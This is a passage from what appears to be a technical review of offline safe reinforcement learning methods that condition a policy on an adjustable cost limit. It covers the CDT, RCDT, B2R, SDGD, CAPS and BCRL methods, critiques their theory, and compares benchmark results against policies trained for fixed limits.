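Suppose half of all crews took a northern channel and half took a southern one. Of these, 20% of the northern voyages and 5% of the southern ones had the requested reward and cost, which is 12.5% of all voyages. The policy then goes north with probability 0.5 × 0.2/0.125, or 80%. The costs of the other northern voyages don't affect this probability, however high they were.

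This can go badly wrong when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose a ship can take a narrow gap or a detour. The gap earns a reward of 10 and has a cost of either 0 or 20, with equal probability. The detour earns 5 and has a cost of 0. The operator asks for a reward of 10 at a cost of 0. Every recorded voyage with that result went through the gap and happened to have no cost, so the policy always takes the gap. Its average cost is 10, and more data of the same kind would not change its choice.

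The paper's main theorem therefore assumes an almost deterministic environment. Let p be the largest probability that a step turns out differently from its usual result, H the number of steps, and α the share of recorded trajectories that match the request from any given starting state. Apart from a constant, the expected reward falls short of the request by at most

pH²(1/α + 2).

For 100 steps and a one-in-a-million chance of a surprise at each, pH² is 0.01. Taking the constant as 1, which is what the proof gives if no step's reward exceeds 1 in size, the bound depends on coverage as follows:

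| Share of data matching the request | Bound on the shortfall |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.12 |
| 1% | 1.02 |
| 0.1% | 10.02 |

When α is small, halving it almost doubles the bound. Few recorded trajectories match a request for high reward at low cost, so the guarantee is weakest for the requests that operators most want to make.

The bound is also very sensitive to chance. If one step in a thousand has an unexpected outcome, the bound at 10% coverage is 120, more than the 100 that an episode could earn. Lowering it to 1 at the same coverage would require no more than about one unexpected outcome in 120,000 steps. If rewards vary continuously, the probability of matching a request exactly is zero, so α is useful in practice only if nearby results count as matches.

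The paper gives the same bound for cost, but the printed inequality limits only how far the expected cost can fall below the request. Safety requires a limit on how far it can rise above the request. In the narrow gap example, the request is 0 and the average cost is 10, which satisfies the inequality. The argument in the proof appears to work in both directions, so this error can probably be fixed.

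### Steering the imitation towards good trajectories

The paper's remedy is the return-cost regularized constrained decision transformer, or RCDT. It keeps CDT's inputs and makes three changes to training.

First, some trajectories count for more than others. A trajectory with total reward R and total cost C has the weight

W = exp(aR) · sigmoid(b(c₀ − C)).

The sigmoid falls smoothly from near 1 for costs well below the reference c₀ to near 0 for costs well above it, and equals one half at c₀. With c₀ = 10, a = 0.02 and b = 0.5, the four robot trips have weights of about 2.2, 2.4, 1.4 and 0.003. Trip 4 has the smallest weight despite its high reward because its cost is well above c₀.

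The second change adds a learned estimate of future reward to the objective, so that the network learns to choose actions with higher estimated reward instead of only copying the recorded ones. The third change subtracts λ times an estimate of future cost. Training adjusts λ like a Lagrange multiplier, but relative to a reference level of cost instead of the operator's limit.

Both cost references are fixed during training, although the operator can change the limit at run time. Trip 4 has almost no weight, even though it is the best example in the log for a limit of 30. In the paper's experiments, the reference level for λ was always 10, while the limits tested went as high as 80. The paper describes this level as a training setting, not a limit, but the penalty still pulls the policy towards low costs whatever limit the operator enters.

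The tests used one trained policy for each of 34 tasks and three cost limits per task, either 10, 20 and 40 or 20, 40 and 80. RCDT's average normalised cost was below 1 on 29 tasks, compared with 23 for CDT. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports only the average over the three limits. A policy with normalised costs of 1.6 at the tightest limit and 0.7 and 0.4 at the other two would average 0.9 and count as safe, even though it exceeded the tightest limit by 60%.

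Removing components from RCDT showed that the cost penalty helps reduce cost. On three running and swimming tasks, using the weights and the reward estimate without the penalty raised cost above CDT's level. On the Hopper task, they raised the normalised cost from 0.22 to 0.54, and adding the penalty lowered it to 0.45.

Another experiment reduced coverage by deleting the 40% of trajectories with the highest rewards. On HalfCheetah, CDT's normalised cost rose from 0.04 to 1.64 and RCDT's from 0.08 to 0.75. On Hopper, RCDT stayed within its limits but its reward fell from 0.80 to 0.46, on a scale where 1 is the highest reward in the original data. On two other tasks, the deletion made little difference to RCDT. Missing data can therefore cause a policy to exceed its cost limit, reduce its reward or have little effect, depending on the task.

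### Relabelling every safe trajectory

Su, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, go further towards making the cost input a ceiling. Their method, B2R, deletes every trajectory that exceeds the limit and relabels all the others so that they start at the limit. For a threshold ε and a trajectory with total cost C, the new cost-to-go at each step is

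old cost-to-go + (ε − C).

With a limit of 10, B2R discards trip 4. It adds 7 to every cost-to-go in trip 1, adds 2 to every cost-to-go in trip 2, and leaves trip 3 unchanged, so all three start at 10. The network now learns to associate an input of 10 with every trip whose cost is at most 10, and the reward target distinguishes between those trips. CDT's augmentation uses the same shift, but only on the best permitted trajectories and with made-up rewards, whereas B2R applies it to all the safe data and keeps the real rewards.

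Su and colleagues compared this shift with three other ways of relabelling: spreading the difference evenly over the steps, adding it at random steps, and multiplying every cost-to-go by ε/C. The shift gave the best overall balance of reward and cost. It is also the only one of the four that always makes the cost-to-go fall by the actual cost of each step, as the input does at run time. Multiplication is also undefined for a trajectory with no cost.

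A simpler way to make CDT safer is to set its cost target below the real limit, but this only helps if the policy responds to the target. Su and colleagues tried targets of 70%, 80% and 90% of the limit. On Car-Circle, the normalised cost fell from 0.90 at the full target to 0.61 at 70%. On a driving task with medium traffic, it stayed between 1.85 and 1.97 whatever the target, while B2R's cost was 0.63.

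The B2R paper also states a theorem that B2R stays within its cost limit with high probability. The theorem assumes that the network implicitly predicts costs accurately and already plans to stay below the limit by half of a safety margin. Even with these assumptions, the printed proof only shows that the cost is at most the limit plus half the margin, which doesn't establish the theorem.

B2R's main version filters and relabels the data for one limit and trains a separate network for each limit, so it is not adjustable. Su and colleagues also tried an adjustable version on three tasks. They prepared the data separately for limits of 10, 20 and 40, merged the three sets and trained one policy. Trip 1 would appear three times in the merged data, starting at 10, 20 and 40. The table shows normalised cost, with reward in brackets.

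| Task | Limit | One policy for all three limits | Separate policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving, easy route, sparse traffic | 10 | 0.48 (0.70) | 0.26 (0.63) |
| | 20 | 1.12 (0.81) | 1.08 (0.80) |
| | 40 | 0.70 (0.86) | 0.81 (0.89) |
| Ball-Circle | 10 | 0.90 (0.68) | 0.81 (0.65) |
| | 20 | 0.76 (0.71) | 0.79 (0.70) |
| | 40 | 0.39 (0.73) | 0.16 (0.65) |
| Ant running | 10 | 0.73 (1.00) | 0.45 (0.98) |
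| | 20 | 0.53 (1.00) | 0.46 (0.99) |
| | 40 | 0.32 (0.99) | 0.34 (1.00) |

The shared policy kept to its limit in eight of nine cases, and the separate policy also exceeded the limit in the ninth. At the tightest limit, the shared policy had a higher cost than the separate policy in all three tasks, which suggests that examples made for looser limits had some influence. On Ball-Circle, its actual cost was about 9, 15 and 16 at the three limits, so doubling the limit from 20 to 40 barely changed the cost. This is expected when the input is treated as a ceiling, because many of the examples for 40 are cautious trajectories. The experiment tested only the three limits used in training.

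Filtering also leaves little data at tight limits. When Su and colleagues kept only 5% of the safe trajectories for a limit of 10, B2R's normalised cost rose from 0.59 to 2.50 on Ball-Circle and from 0.34 to 2.37 on Drone-Circle. When they kept 20%, it stayed below 1 on both tasks.

### Generating a plan within the limit

CDT, RCDT and B2R choose one action at a time, so a small error can put the agent in a state where the next prediction is worse. A diffusion planner generates a sequence of states and actions together. It learns to remove noise added to recorded trajectories. To make a new plan, it starts from pure noise and removes the noise in many small steps. The agent carries out the first few actions and then plans again.

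TREBI, a 2023 diffusion planner designed for budgets that change in real time, enforces the limit during this clean-up. A separate network predicts the cost of the half-finished plan, and its gradient pushes the plan towards lower cost. In *Decoupled Guidance Diffusion for Adaptive Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on several tasks the predicted cost of noisy plans correlated only weakly and unstably with the true cost, so the push towards safety can come at the wrong moment.

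Their own planner, SDGD, treats cost and reward differently. It aims to sample from

p(τ|ε) ∝ p_data(τ) · 1[C(τ) ≤ ε] · exp(ηR(τ)).

The first factor keeps a plan τ similar to the recorded trajectories. The second is 1 if the plan's cost is within the limit and 0 otherwise, which rules out any plan over the limit. The third favours plans with more reward, and η sets how strongly.

SDGD's plan generator is a single network trained to remove noise both with the cost limit as an input and without it. At each denoising step, SDGD takes the direction the network predicts with the limit and adds w times the difference between that direction and the one predicted without the limit. This technique, called classifier-free guidance, amplifies the features that distinguish plans within the limit from plans in general. A reward predictor then adds a smaller push towards plans with higher reward.

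When Chen and colleagues swapped the two roles, using a gradient for cost and an input for reward, the planner broke its cost limit on all five tasks tested, whereas SDGD stayed within the limit on all five. SDGD still needs a careful balance between the cost input and the reward gradient. On a driving benchmark with the strongest reward gradient tested, the normalised cost was 1.84 at w = 1 and 0.52 at w = 4. At w = 8 it fell to 0.21, but the reward dropped from 0.45 to 0.31.

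### Keeping the reward push from adding cost

A reward predictor trained on raw data can push the agent towards exceeding the cost limit. If fast drivers in the log earned more reward but also crashed more, steering the agent towards high reward also makes crashes more likely. SDGD therefore changes the rewards from which the predictor learns, which Chen and colleagues call feasible trajectory relabelling. It subtracts a large penalty from a trajectory's total reward if the trajectory incurs any cost in its first few steps, which the agent would carry out before planning again. It does not penalise later costs, because the agent may still avoid them by replanning.

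The penalty is large enough to put every trajectory with an early cost below every trajectory without one. If rewards range from 0 to 1 per step, the plan has 32 steps and the discount factor is 0.99, the highest possible total is about 27.5, so the penalty has to exceed 27.5. The penalty is the same for every limit, so an operator who raises the limit from 10 to 80 still gets a reward predictor that scores any immediate cost as worse than earning nothing, which may keep the planner from using the extra allowance.

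Chen and colleagues analyse the effect to first order, which means that they treat the reward push as a small disturbance to a plan that the limit has already shaped. They show that relabelling lowers the final cost, compared with using raw rewards, by an amount proportional to the penalty, minus an error term. The result depends on three assumptions:

- The on-off test for early cost has a smooth stand-in, so that it has a gradient.
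- With high probability, moving a plan away from early costs also lowers its total cost.
- The effects that the first-order calculation ignores are smaller than the predicted reduction.

The second assumption fails when a small cost now avoids a larger one later, as when a car briefly crosses a line to get around an obstruction. The third is hard to reconcile with the choice of penalty, because a penalty large enough to outweigh all rewards is not obviously a small disturbance. The proposition also concludes only that relabelling gives a lower cost than raw rewards do, and that cost may still be over the limit. If raw rewards raise a plan's cost from 8 to 14 and relabelling brings it down to 11, the proposition holds but the plan still breaks a limit of 10.

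The experiments give better support for the method than the theory does. Without relabelling, pushing harder for reward raised the reward but took the cost over the limit, while with relabelling the cost stayed within the limit. Penalising costs over a longer stretch at the start made the planner more conservative.

Chen and colleagues tested one trained SDGD model at cost limits of 10, 20 and 30 on four tasks. SDGD kept its cost below each limit and earned more reward as the limit rose. Most of the comparison methods either exceeded the tight limits or stayed too cautious at the loose ones. Chen and colleagues also raised the limit during an episode, from 1 to 3 and then to 10, and SDGD stayed below the limit in force each time. Lowering the limit would be a harder test, because the agent may already be in a position where it can't avoid further cost.

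SDGD makes about 2.1 decisions per second on a workstation graphics card, compared with 1.1 for TREBI. SDGD's rate may be enough for a ship but is too slow for many robots.

### Learning critics from the same records

Even with these relabelling schemes, imitating whole trajectories can miss low-cost routes that combine parts of different recorded trips. In the earlier example of two routes that meet at a crossing, the northern route costs 8 before the crossing and 2 after it, and the southern route costs 2 before and 8 after. If every recorded robot stayed on one route, every trip in the log costs 10, and B2R would have no data left for a limit of 5. But a robot that starts on the southern route and finishes on the northern one incurs a cost of only 4. A critic can learn that the northern ending costs 2 and combine it with the southern start, which is known as stitching in offline reinforcement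 learning. However, an error in the critic's cost estimates can then make the policy exceed the limit, which is the problem CDT was meant to avoid.

Constraint-conditioned actor-critic (CCAC, 2025) takes this approach and gives the cost limit to both the policy and its critics. The critics take the limit as an input because an action's future cost depends on what the agent does afterwards, which depends on the limit. For example, pulling out to overtake may lead to a cost of 3 under a limit of 5, because the policy soon pulls back in, but a cost of 15 under a limit of 20. CCAC learns only from recorded data, so it cannot correct its critics with new episodes as CCPO can. In the Singapore Strait test described earlier, CCAC never reached its goal. C2IQL (2025) also conditions its value estimates on the limit and, like BCRL, builds on implicit Q-learning.

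*Q-learning Penalized Transformer for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines critics with a sequence model. Its policy, QPT, has the same inputs as CDT and uses the same augmentation for impossible requests. QPT is trained to imitate the recorded actions, prefer actions with a high estimated future reward and avoid those with a high estimated future cost. RCDT has a similar training objective, but QPT also uses its critics at run time. It considers several candidate actions, rejects those whose estimated cost is above the limit and takes the one with the highest estimated reward from the rest. The limit therefore serves as a maximum when the agent acts, and the operator needs much less trial and error to choose a reward target.

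The check depends on an accurate cost estimate, and two features of QPT's cost critic could make that estimate less reliable. First, the method as printed trains both the reward and cost critics with the lower of two estimates. This is a common way to avoid overestimating reward, but it makes actions look safer than using the higher cost estimate would. Second, the cost critic receives the state and action but not the limit. It therefore gives a single estimate for pulling out to overtake, whereas CCAC's critic can give 3 under one limit and 15 under another. However, Hu and colleagues report that QPT adapts robustly to changed limits without retraining.

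### Several limits at once

Real systems often have more than one kind of cost, such as collisions, speeding and energy use. A sequence model can take a separate target for each, and the coverage analysis behind RCDT extends to this case. But the share of data that matches every target shrinks quickly as costs are added. Suppose 10% of trajectories match the requested reward and 10% match each requested cost, all independently. Then 1% of the data matches the whole request with one cost, and 0.01% with three. The factor 1/α + 2 in the bound, where α is this share, rises from 102 to 10,002.

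In practice the matches are not independent, which can help or hurt. Drivers who speed also tend to have more collisions, so a log may contain many trips with little of either and many with a lot of both. If an operator allows some speeding but no collisions, few recorded trips will match that combination.

CORMA is designed for such combinations. Treating each limit as a ceiling should make these combinations easier to cover. A trip with costs of 3 and 4 is an example of only that pair under exact matching, but relabelling like B2R's could make it an example for limits of 5 and 5, 5 and 20, or 20 and 5. If no recorded trip met both limits, the policy still has nothing to copy, and only a critic that combines parts of different trips could find a way to meet them.

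## Is one adjustable policy as good as policies trained for fixed limits?

An adjustable policy avoids retraining, but an operator who only needs a limit of 10 might still do better with a policy trained for 10. For offline methods, most of the evidence comes from the DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning) benchmark, which runs the same tests on both kinds of policy.

### How DSRL scores a policy

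Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collected more than 75,000 trajectories from 38 simulated tasks. The team is largely the one that developed the constrained decision transformer (CDT). The tasks belong to three families:

- **Safety Gym** has 21 tasks. In 16 of them, a simple robot or a car reaches goals, presses buttons, pushes a box or drives in circles. In the other five, a legged or swimming robot moves forward under a speed limit.
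- **Bullet Safety Gym** has eight tasks, with the same Circle and Run designs as in CCPO's experiments. Its episodes are shorter.
- **MetaDrive** has nine driving tasks, one for each combination of three road types and three traffic densities.

Normalised reward is 0 at the lowest total reward on record for the task and 1 at the highest. Normalised cost is the policy's cost divided by its limit, and a method counts as safe on a task if its average normalised cost is at most 1. Each method runs at limits of 20, 40 and 80 in Safety Gym and 10, 20 and 40 in the other two families. An adjustable method uses the same trained policy at all three limits, while a fixed-limit method trains a new policy for each. Each published figure is an average over 180 episodes, from three training runs with 20 episodes per run at each limit.

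### What the average hides

As noted earlier for RCDT, an average over three limits can hide a violation at the tightest one. It can even pass a policy that ignores its limit altogether. Compare two invented policies, one that ignores its limit and one that always uses 90% of it:

| | Cost at limit 10 | Cost at limit 20 | Cost at limit 40 | Mean normalised cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the limit | 17 | 17 | 17 | 0.99 |
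| Follows the limit | 9 | 18 | 36 | 0.90 |

Both count as safe, although the first exceeds the tightest limit by 70%. Because each limit is double the one before, a policy with the same cost at every limit passes if that cost is at most about 1.71 times the tightest limit. A policy can also pass on average while violating the loosest limit. With limits of 10, 20 and 40, costs of 6, 12 and 60 give a mean cost-to-limit ratio of 0.90, even though the last cost is 20 units too high.

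A plot of actual cost against the requested limit shows these failures. On the diagonal, cost equals the limit. The first policy ignores its input, so its line is flat. The line crosses the diagonal at 17, so the policy is unsafe at every limit below 17. A good policy's line stays on or below the diagonal and rises with the limit until a larger budget no longer increases reward. The line's height above the diagonal is the violation in units of cost, and its depth below the diagonal is the unused budget.

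### A few policies and a rule for choosing between them

Constraint-adaptive policy switching (CAPS) is a compromise between a single conditioned network and a library with one policy per limit. *Constraint-Adaptive Policy Switching for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a crop-spraying drone that should cover as much of a field as its battery allows.

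CAPS runs an ordinary offline RL algorithm twice on the same data, once to maximise reward and once to minimise cost. This produces two policies and two Q-functions, Q_r for reward and Q_c for cost. CAPS can also train policies that maximise Q_r − λQ_c for a few fixed values of λ. All the policies share one network except for their output layers.

At run time, every policy proposes an action, and CAPS chooses among them at each state:

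1. It keeps the actions for which the cost so far plus Q_c is within the limit.
2. It takes the remaining action with the highest Q_r.
3. If no action remains, it takes the one with the lowest Q_c.

In CAPS, Q_c estimates the cost if the agent minimises cost after the proposed action, so the first step checks whether the agent could still finish within the limit. BCRL applies nearly the same test, but it also trains its reward policy with the budget as an input. The policies and Q-functions in CAPS never take the limit as an input.

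Suppose the drone has used 6 units of battery. The reward policy proposes flying to a distant strip, with Q_c = 5 and Q_r = 20, and the cost policy proposes turning back, with Q_c = 2 and Q_r = 12. With a limit of 10, the drone turns back because flying to the strip would bring the total to 11. With a limit of 12, both actions stay within the limit, and the drone flies to the strip, which has the higher Q_r.

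The second step can use the budget badly, because Q_r is estimated as if the agent will maximise reward from then on without any limit. Suppose 4 units remain and the drone will pass two strips that each cost 4 to spray. The first earns 5 and the second earns 15. Q_r is 20 for spraying the first strip, because it includes the reward from both, and 15 for skipping it. Under CAPS, the drone therefore sprays the first strip, has no budget left for the second, and earns 5 instead of 15. A reward estimate that took the remaining budget into account would avoid this mistake.

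Chemingui and colleagues prove a bound on expected cost, assuming a perfect Q_c. The bound depends on v, the largest difference in minimum future cost between two states that could follow the same action. Over T steps, the expected cost is at most Tv above the limit, or at most Tv above the minimum achievable cost if the limit is impossible to meet. In a deterministic environment, v is zero and the bound is tight. With 300 steps and v = 0.1, however, the bound for a limit of 10 is 40. Chemingui and colleagues expect v to be small in most of the benchmark tasks.

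Two policies were enough for CAPS when it used implicit Q-learning. Its average reward on Safety Gym was 0.36 with two policies and 0.35 with four or eight, at almost the same cost. Sharing the network body between policies made little difference with implicit Q-learning, but it was essential with the other algorithm tested, SAC with added imitation of the recorded data. There, sharing raised the average reward on Safety Gym from 0.00 to 0.37, but it also raised the cost from 0.38 to 1.02.

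They also tried replacing Q_c with estimates of what each policy would cost if the agent kept following it. These estimates exceeded the limit so often that the agent kept falling back on the lowest-cost action, and its reward dropped.

### CAPS and CDT at one limit at a time

With results averaged over three limits, as is usual, CAPS with implicit Q-learning was safe on 34 of the 38 tasks. Chemingui and colleagues also counted the safe tasks at each limit separately for both CAPS and CDT.

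| Limit in Safety Gym | Limit in the other two families | Tasks within limit, CAPS | Tasks within limit, CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 18 | 11 |
| 20 | 10 | 28 | 16 |
| 30 | 15 | 31 | 19 |
| 40 | 20 | 33 | 20 |
| 60 | 30 | 33 | 22 |
| 80 | 40 | 33 | 25 |

At the tightest limits in the standard test, 20 and 10, CAPS was safe on 28 tasks, compared with 34 when judged by the average. When the limits were halved to 10 and 5, it failed on more than half of the tasks.

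Multiplying the published normalised costs by their limits gives the actual costs, which are the points one would plot:

| Task | Method | Cost at limit 10 | Cost at limit 30 | Cost at limit 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetahVelocity | CAPS | 3 | 23 | 50 |
| PointCircle1 | CAPS | 13 | 22 | 38 |
| PointCircle1 | CDT | 6 | 23 | 55 |
| PointButton2 | CAPS | 28 | 33 | 31 |
| PointButton2 | CDT | 93 | 89 | 97 |

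Both methods respond to the limit on PointCircle1, but neither does on PointButton2, where a robot must press the right buttons among hazards. CAPS still counts as safe on PointButton2, with an average of 0.75 over the standard limits.

CAPS fails on PointButton2 because its cost-minimising policy, which is supposed to be the fallback, doesn't keep the cost low enough. When Chemingui and colleagues ran that policy alone, the average cost was 21, so a rule that picks between it and a riskier policy has little chance of getting down to the limit of 10. The limit is achievable, because SDGD, the diffusion planner from the previous section, had a cost of about 9 on the same task and limit.

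### Five adjustable methods on the same tasks

Brahmanage and Kumar compared BCRL with four other adjustable methods on all 38 tasks. Each cell gives the mean normalised cost and its spread, with normalised reward in brackets.

| Method | Safety Gym | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 1.06 ± 0.59 (0.54) | 1.04 ± 1.65 (0.68) | 0.80 ± 0.61 (0.42) |
| CAPS | 0.76 ± 1.43 (0.36) | 0.86 ± 1.82 (0.57) | 0.54 ± 0.69 (0.38) |
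| CCAC | 3.18 ± 5.24 (0.41) | 1.07 ± 2.04 (0.54) | 0.07 ± 0.06 (−0.06) |
| LSPC | 1.10 ± 1.75 (0.34) | 1.01 ± 1.35 (0.60) | 1.24 ± 0.89 (0.74) |
| BCRL | 0.57 ± 0.68 (0.38) | 0.67 ± 0.46 (0.58) | 0.81 ± 0.27 (0.69) |

BCRL's average cost was within the limit on every task. CAPS was the only other method with an average cost below 1 in all three families. CAPS earned about as much reward as BCRL on the robot tasks but much less on the driving tasks. CCAC had almost no cost in MetaDrive, but its reward there was below the lowest on record, so it wasn't driving usefully.

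CDT's 1.06 on Safety Gym and CCAC's 3.18 both fail the pass mark, which doesn't account for how far a policy exceeds the limit. CDT was 6% over the limit on average and earned over 40% more reward than BCRL. An operator with a hard limit has to reject CDT, but one who can set the target a little lower might prefer it, if CDT responds to the target on their task.

The spreads are large and hard to compare. On PointButton1, BCRL's normalised cost was 0.79 ± 2.10. Costs can't be negative, so many episodes must have had low costs and a few very high ones. Spreads this wide must include variation between individual episodes as well as between training runs. The figures for task families also mix two calculations. BCRL's is the average of its spreads on single tasks, while those for CAPS and CCAC match a standard deviation pooled over all tasks, which is never smaller than that average. Pooling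 BCRL's results the same way raises its Safety Gym spread from 0.68 to about 0.84, still well below the 1.43 for CAPS.

### Why published results disagree

Researchers usually run competing methods themselves, and they have more reason to tune their own. Brahmanage and Kumar used an automated search to help choose BCRL's settings for each family. They ran CAPS, CCAC and LSPC with the settings those methods' developers had published, and copied CDT's results from DSRL.

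Chemingui and colleagues report a cost of 0.72 and a reward of 0.36 for CAPS on Safety Gym, close to the 0.76 and 0.36 in BCRL's comparison.

CDT's reported results vary more. The main table in the DSRL paper gives an average cost of 1.01 on Safety Gym instead of 1.06, but only because it leaves out six of the 21 tasks. When Chemingui and colleagues ran CDT again, they got the same average reward of 0.54 but a cost of 1.66. The reason is unclear, but they point out that CDT's developers set its reward targets by hand for each task without explaining how. For new limits, Chemingui and colleagues had to guess the targets by interpolation or extrapolation.

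LSPC's results depend on when training stops. Its developers tested the policy every 20,000 steps during a million-step training run and reported the best version. Brahmanage and Kumar stopped after 100,000 or 200,000 steps and used the final policy, arguing that an offline learner has no simulator in which to find the best version. When they repeated the developers' procedure, LSPC's average cost in MetaDrive fell from 1.24 to about 0.40, with a reward of about 0.72, so it beat BCRL there on both measures.

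Chen and colleagues tested SDGD and seven other methods with a single cost limit of 10 on every task. SDGD met the limit on 36 of the 38 tasks, compared with 21 for CAPS, 20 for CCAC and 16 for CDT. On the other two tasks, its cost was 2.7 times the limit (PointCircle1) and 4.6 times the limit (DroneCircle), and its reward on DroneCircle was negative.

The count of 21 safe tasks for CAPS is consistent with the higher count of 34 in its own paper. A limit of 10 is half the tightest standard limit in Safety Gym and equal to the tightest in the other two families. Based on Chemingui and colleagues' table of limits, CAPS should be safe on between 18 and 28 tasks at that limit.

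Two groups report very different costs for CCAC on CarRun, and the choice of limits can't explain the gap. In BCRL's comparison, CCAC's normalised cost averaged 0.68 over limits of 10, 20 and 40, so at a limit of 10 it was at most three times that, or 2.04. Chen and colleagues report 18.13 at the same limit, so the two groups must have ended up with very different policies.

No published test compares SDGD with BCRL. SDGD's 36 tasks at a tight limit may be more impressive than BCRL's 38 averaged over looser limits, but only a test at the same limits could show whether it is.

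### Against policies trained for one limit

In an appendix, Brahmanage and Kumar compare BCRL with four methods that train a separate policy for each limit, using results from DSRL. The simplest, BC-Safe, deletes every recorded trajectory that exceeds the limit and imitates the rest. BCQ-Lag adds a Lagrange multiplier to an offline Q-learning method, COptiDICE reweights the recorded data to fit the constraint, and CPQ treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe. Each cell gives normalised cost, with reward in brackets.

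| Method | Safety Gym | Bullet Safety Gym | MetaDrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| BC-Safe | 0.75 (0.34) | 0.82 (0.52) | 0.58 (0.18) |
| BCQ-Lag | 3.29 (0.50) | 3.11 (0.74) | 2.05 (0.54) |
| COptiDICE | 2.65 (0.37) | 2.55 (0.55) | 2.77 (0.58) |
| CPQ | 2.79 (0.27) | 1.12 (0.33) | 0.06 (−0.06) |
| BCRL (one policy for all limits) | 0.57 (0.38) | 0.67 (0.58) | 0.81 (0.69) |

Knowing the limit in advance didn't keep the three more elaborate methods within it. Liu and colleagues blame errors in the estimated cost. BC-Safe, which doesn't estimate cost, was safe on 31 of 38 tasks, more than CDT in any of the comparisons above. It earned somewhat less reward than BCRL on the robot tasks and far less on the driving tasks, where removing unsafe trips may also remove most of the good driving.

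The results were similar in the test at a limit of 10. FISOR, which takes no budget and is designed to avoid cost altogether, met the limit on 27 tasks, fewer than SDGD but more than CAPS, CCAC or CDT.

These tables compare different algorithms, most of the fixed-limit ones several years older than BCRL and SDGD. They show that a good adjustable policy can beat a weak specialised one, but they can't isolate the price of being adjustable. For that, someone has to train the same method both ways, and only a few studies, all described earlier, have done so:

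- B2R kept to its limit in eight of nine cases, whether one policy covered all three limits or each limit had its own.
- In Ko and colleagues' mobile network, the adjustable policy saved nearly as much energy as single-limit policies.
- Bohez and colleagues' adjustable walking robot met its target speeds, but at the highest one its penalty was much larger than that of a robot trained for that speed alone.

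This evidence suggests that an adjustable policy loses little performance when neighbouring limits call for similar behaviour. It loses more when they need different skills, such as a new gait, and the network fails to learn them all. CCPO's test against separately trained policies doesn't change this conclusion, because those policies' actions had to be blended at most of the limits tested.

### When to retrain

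Training a separate policy for each limit is better if an operator needs only two or three limits and knows them in advance. If they are trained offline, the policies can all learn from the same records, so each one doesn't need its own experience. Training can also be quick. BCRL took between 7 and 18 minutes per task on one graphics card, depending on the task family. On a running task, CAPS took about half an hour and CDT took two and a half hours.

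Testing may take more effort than training. Suppose an inspector must be 95% confident that a policy's average cost is below its limit, and the policy behaves like BCRL on PointButton1, with a mean cost of 0.79 and a standard deviation of 2.10. By the usual approximation, this takes about 270 episodes at a single limit. DSRL runs each trained policy for only 20 episodes per limit and averages over three training runs, although an operator will use just one of the resulting networks. Approving a policy at ten limits would take about 2,700 episodes and leave the limits in between untested. If the law or a customer requires approval at one limit, a policy trained and frozen for that limit is easier to justify.

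Very tight limits may be another reason to train a separate policy, since CAPS and CDT both failed most often at those limits and violations there may have the worst consequences. A policy trained for one limit still needs testing, because BCQ-Lag and COptiDICE exceeded limits they had been trained for.

An adjustable policy is the better choice when nobody can list the limits beforehand, or when the limit may change during an episode. It can also help people choose a limit. Chemingui and colleagues mention decision-makers who want to see quickly what different limits would mean, for example when managing water and fertiliser on a farm. These decision-makers could use an adjustable policy to compare limits, choose one, and then train and test a separate policy for that limit alone.
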